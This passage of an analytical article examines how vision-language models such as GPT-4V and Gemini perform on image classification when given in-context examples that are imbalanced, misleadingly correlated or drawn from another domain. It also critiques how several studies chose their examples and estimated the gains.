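| Gemini | XCOVFour | 73.2 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Gemini | NIH-Chest | 64.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 62.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemini | CT-XCOV | 71.7 | 65.9 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 74.2 |

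Accuracy was lower with unbalanced examples than with balanced ones in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 13 points. The two exceptions are GPT-4V's scores on XCOVFour with more examples of the first class.

Zhang and colleagues observed that the models' answers shifted along with the proportions in the prompt. A model that treats the examples as a guide to how common each class is would behave this way. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class 1 against class 2 for an image *x* are

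$$\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(2\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid 1)}{P(x\mid 2)}\times\frac{P(1)}{P(2)}$$

Suppose an X-ray fits pneumonia three times as well as it fits a healthy lung. With balanced classes, the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability of pneumonia is 75%. If the prompt contains one pneumonia example and seven healthy ones, and the model adopts these proportions, the odds become 3 to 7 and the probability falls to 30%, so the model would answer "healthy". The same mechanism could explain GPT-4V's gains on XCOVFour, because extra examples of one class can correct a model that leans too far towards the other.

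However, the individual figures are unreliable. A 1:7 split should do more harm than 2:6, but in 4 of the 12 comparisons the more extreme split gave the higher accuracy. GPT-4V scored 54.0% on CT-XCOV with four examples of each class, but 43.8% in the 2024 test with eight matched examples, which should be nearly the same task. This 10-point difference is larger than most of the losses in the table. The 22 losses are also not independent, because every unbalanced score in a row is compared with the same balanced score. If the balanced examples happened to give an unusually high score, all four unbalanced scores would look worse by comparison.

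A better design repeats the test with several sets of examples. Wang and colleagues drew ten sets for each combination of task and number of examples, balanced the labels wherever possible, and reported the average accuracy and its spread. Balancing the labels keeps label frequencies from explaining a gain, and the spread shows how much accuracy depends on the particular examples.

### A misleading correlation

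In the third test, Zhang and colleagues made the domain predict the class in the examples and then reversed the relationship in the test images. With camera traps, the design would look like this:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bobcat** | Examples | Test images |
| **Coyote** | Test images | Examples |

A model that learns from the examples to label images from camera A "bobcat" gets every test image wrong, while a model that uses only the animal's appearance is unaffected. The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, in percent, with zero, two, four and eight examples.

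| Dataset | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 89.6 → 49.0 → 78.4 → 80.3 | 46.9 → 64.1 → 56.3 → 58.3 |
| DomainNet (styles) | 85.0 → 73.0 → 93.0 → 97.0 | 93.9 → 91.9 → 94.0 → 86.0 |
| iWildCam (camera trap) | 80.0 → 86.0 → 81.0 → 88.0 | 92.9 → 78.6 → 85.4 → 93.6 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 50.0 → 53.0 → 55.0 → 47.0 | 51.0 → 52.0 → 52.1 → 54.1 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 49.0 → 53.0 → 52.0 → 51.0 | 58.7 → 62.6 → 64.3 → 64.6 |

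The largest drop was in GPT-4V's accuracy on coloured digits, which fell from 89.6% to 49.0% with two examples. Guessing or always giving the same answer would score about the same, while consistently following the misleading cue would score close to 0%. The examples therefore seem to have confused the model more than they taught it the wrong rule. Gemini's accuracy on the same task rose.

Accuracy was higher with examples than without them in 21 of the 30 cases. The correlation could still have lowered accuracy relative to the same number of examples without it. Zhang and colleagues did not include this control, but their matched tests from 2024 provide a rough one for some datasets. On HAM10000, GPT-4V's accuracy rose by 20.3 points with eight matched examples, 13.9 with eight from another domain, and only 2.0 with eight that had the misleading correlation. For Gemini, the corresponding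 gains were 18.2, 18.2 and 5.9 points.

The test images were not the same in each case, so these differences are approximate. Still, the correlation seems to have removed most of the benefit. Such a correlation could easily occur in practice if, for example, a user takes all the tumour examples from one hospital and all the normal tissue from another. Taking examples of both classes from each hospital avoids the problem.

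It is less clear why GPT-4V recovered on coloured digits with more examples. Colour correlates perfectly with the label in all eight examples, so the extra ones contain no evidence about whether colour or shape determines the label. The label can show which feature matters if the model already knows what the label means, as with the name of an animal, but a model that cannot tell a tumour from normal tissue lacks this knowledge.

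### Why did one random example lower Gemini's accuracy?

Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini one labelled example from another hospital or source. They chose the example at random, by how similar its features were to the test image's, or with their own method, InvariantSelectPR. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Classes | No example | Random | Nearest | InvariantSelectPR |
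|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 2 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 62.8 |
| COVID (X-ray) | 3 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 7 | 32.6 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 40.9 |
| NIH-Chest (X-ray) | 15 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.4 |

The random example lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 8.2 points. (For HAM10000 and NIH-Chest, the text gives drops of 4.2 and 3.7 points, but the published accuracies imply 6.9 and 4.3.) These drops appear to contradict the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found with examples from another domain.

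The most likely explanation is the number of examples relative to the number of classes. Two examples can show both classes of a two-class task, as in the test by Han and colleagues. A single example shows only one class, the most extreme label imbalance possible. On HAM10000, a single example leaves six of the seven classes without one. If the model tends to repeat the label it has just seen, it will usually be wrong.

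The losses fit this explanation. Gemini lost less than 1% of its no-example accuracy on the dataset with two classes, 16% on the one with three, 21% on the one with seven and 33% on the one with fifteen. Four datasets are too few to prove a trend, and they also differ in ways other than the number of classes.

More random examples did not solve the problem. Gemini's accuracy fell further as Zhou and colleagues increased the number from one to seven on Camelyon17 and HAM10000. Missing classes could explain part of this for HAM10000. Even if all seven classes were equally common among the source images, seven random examples would on average cover only

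$$7\left(1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^7\right)\approx 4.6$$

of them. This cannot explain the decline on Camelyon17, where seven random patches would nearly always include both classes.

The images are unlikely to explain the difference, since both studies used HAM10000, Camelyon17 and chest X-rays. The model version explains little, because the 2024 gains also come from an early Gemini Pro model. But the choice of model matters. On HAM10000, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus improved substantially with one example, even when it was chosen at random.

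The prompts could have contributed. Zhang and colleagues repeat the whole question, the label list and the answer for each example. Zhou and colleagues give only a number and a class for each example, which makes it easier to mistake which picture the question refers to.

We also don't know whether Gemini lost accuracy because the example came from another hospital. Zhou and colleagues did not test an example from the same hospital as the test images for comparison, and in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o often lost accuracy with its first few examples even though they matched the test images.

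The effect of adding an example also varies widely between domains, which the averages do not show. On one part of the COVID dataset, the random example lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 38.7%, but on the other, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 49.9%. With InvariantSelectPR, accuracy on the first part was still only 39.9%. This pattern could arise if the model tends to favour labels that are common in one part and rare in the other.

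### How can a program choose the examples?

The usual alternative to random selection of examples is to choose the labelled images whose CLIP features are most similar to the test image's. This can fail when hospitals stain tissue differently, because the chosen images may be similar in colour to the test image but belong to a different class.

The nearest images can also be nearly identical to each other, so that several examples add little more than one. Martvel and colleagues got their best results on wound photographs with a method that penalises such repetition, called maximal marginal relevance. It starts with the image most similar to the test image *q* and then repeatedly adds the candidate *i* with the highest value of

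$$0.7\,s(q,i)-0.3\,\max_{j\in R}s(i,j)$$

where *s* is the cosine similarity and *R* contains the images chosen so far. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.90 to the test image and 0.95 to an image already in the prompt. It scores 0.345. Another has similarities of 0.85 and 0.60 and scores 0.415, so the program picks the second one although it looks slightly less like the test image.

*InvariantSelectPR* instead changes the encoder. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder for each dataset on labelled images from the source domains, using the loss

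$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCI}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CCI}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}\right]$$

The first part, *L*<sub>cls</sub>, is an ordinary classification loss, which is high when the encoder gives the correct class a low probability. In the second part, *z* is the feature vector of an image and *z*<sup>+</sup> is the vector of another image of the same class, possibly from a different hospital. The sum covers *z*<sup>+</sup> and the vectors of images of other classes. Zhou and colleagues set both λ and the temperature τ to 1.

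For example, a tumour patch might be compared with a tumour patch from another hospital and a normal patch that has the same stain as the first. If its dot product with each is 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the dot product with the other tumour patch to 3 and lowers the one with the normal patch to 1, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The encoder therefore learns to place images of the same class close together, even when they come from different hospitals.

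With one example, InvariantSelectPR raised Gemini's accuracy by 8.6 points on Camelyon17 and 8.3 on HAM10000. With seven examples, the gains were 34.2 and 16.9 points, which implies accuracies of about 88% and 50%.

### How much does Gemini contribute?

Most of these gains probably come from training the encoder. Zhou and colleagues also used a fine-tuned CLIP encoder as a classifier without Gemini. The table compares the two approaches in percentage points. The InvariantSelectPR results use whichever number of examples, from one to seven, gave the best accuracy.

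| Dataset | Fine-tuned encoder compared with Gemini without examples | Further gain from Gemini with InvariantSelectPR |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | +32.4 | +1.4 |
| HAM10000 | +12.3 | +4.4 |
| NIH-Chest | −1.5 | +1.6 |
| COVID | −5.3 | +6.4 |

The encoder alone therefore achieved about 95% of the 34.2-point gain on Camelyon17 and 73% of the 16.9-point gain on HAM10000. With 450 test images, Gemini's remaining leads over the encoder, 1.4 and 4.4 points, could be sampling error. Picking the best number of examples after seeing the results also slightly favours Gemini. On the other two datasets, where the fine-tuned encoder did worse than Gemini without examples, the chosen examples raised Gemini's accuracy by at most about a point.

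A vote over the labels of the retrieved images might have done as well as Gemini, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. The fine-tuned encoder classified about 87% of the Camelyon17 patches correctly, so the nearest labelled patch should usually have the right label. Copying that label would probably be far more accurate than Gemini with one example, which scored 62.8%. With seven examples Gemini reached about 88%, roughly what a vote over the retrieved labels might achieve.

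Tests of an older open model, IDEFICS, support this suspicion. *What Makes Multimodal In Context Learning Work* reports that choosing similar examples raised its classification scores by 10 to 50%. Removing the pictures from these examples or replacing them with random ones did not significantly lower the scores, but replacing the labels with random ones lowered them a lot. IDEFICS evidently relied on the retrieved labels. The larger models that Martvel and colleagues tested beat a vote over the examples they were given, but those examples came from the same collection as the test images.

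Switching to DINO, an encoder that learned from images without labels, can provide part of the benefit of fine-tuning CLIP without any labelled training. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini only the nearest example, its average accuracy over the four datasets was 39.1% using the original CLIP encoder to find that example, 41.8% using DINO, and 43.1% using the fine-tuned CLIP encoder. Switching to DINO therefore gave about two thirds of the average improvement from fine-tuning.

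### Could the right example add 40 points?

Zhou and colleagues estimate that a suitable example could raise Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 by 40.25 percentage points. They took 77 patches from one hospital and asked Gemini to classify each one 50 times, each time with a different example from the other hospitals. Without examples, Gemini classified 42 patches (54.55%) correctly, not 44 as printed in the paper. For 73 patches (94.8%), at least one of the 50 examples led to the right answer.

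This count is a poor measure of what better examples could achieve, because a model that guesses would do just as well. If each answer is a coin flip, the probability of at least one right answer in 50 is

$$1-0.5^{50}\approx 0.999999999999999$$

so we would expect a guessing model to "solve" all 77 patches. Even a model with only a 10% chance of being right each time would solve 99.5% of them. The four patches that Gemini never got right show that its answers were not independent coin flips, but they do not make the 40-point estimate more credible. To choose the successful example for each patch, one would also have to know the correct answer already.

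Zhou and colleagues also cite a patch with a mean accuracy of 70% and a variance of 21% as evidence that the examples have varying effects. But the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome follows from its mean (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), so the 21% adds no information. The answers for this patch did change between prompts, though some of the changes could be due to randomness in Gemini's text generation. Repeating an identical prompt 50 times would show how much the answers vary from randomness alone.

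### Related tests from 2024 to 2026

Later studies have tested mismatches other than a difference in hospital between the examples and the test images. *Mimicking or Reasoning* took examples from one dataset of questions about images and test questions from another. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with matched examples but hardly improved with mismatched ones. Choosing similar examples beat random selection only when they came from the same dataset as the test questions.

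Part of this loss occurred because the examples from the other collection had answers in a different style, and a correct two-word answer counted as wrong when the expected answer had only one word. A closed list of labels largely avoids this problem, so the loss may be smaller in image classification.

In *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (2024), by contrast, irrelevant examples did not harm the models tested, and nearly all did better with them than with no examples. Retrieved examples were only 3.84% better than random ones on average. These results combine several kinds of task, including describing pictures, so they do not rule out the losses that Zhou and colleagues found on medical images.

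*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) found that accuracy can also collapse when the examples are correct and match the test images. Without examples, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL sorted small photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy. With 64 examples, its accuracy fell to 38%, although it still answered in the required form. Some models were unaffected, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model, also lost accuracy as examples were added.

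A drop in accuracy with examples from another source therefore does not, on its own, show that the source caused the drop. Rostami also found models that stayed accurate as examples were added but could not learn a new rule from them. Testing whether a model copes with a shift requires checking that examples help both when they match the test images and when they differ.

Rostami reduced the collapse in open models by training a small set of extra parameters in the projector and the early and middle layers of the language model. After training on one artificial task, a model that had been at chance with 16 examples reached 71% accuracy on small photographs and 60% on pictures of clothing. Users of GPT or Gemini cannot change the model's layers in this way.

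*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on medical images with unusual anatomy. For 170 questions, the prompt included one typical and one atypical example of the same question type, with the correct answers, in random order. The models remained less accurate on atypical images than on typical ones, so one atypical example was evidently not enough for them to recognise another.
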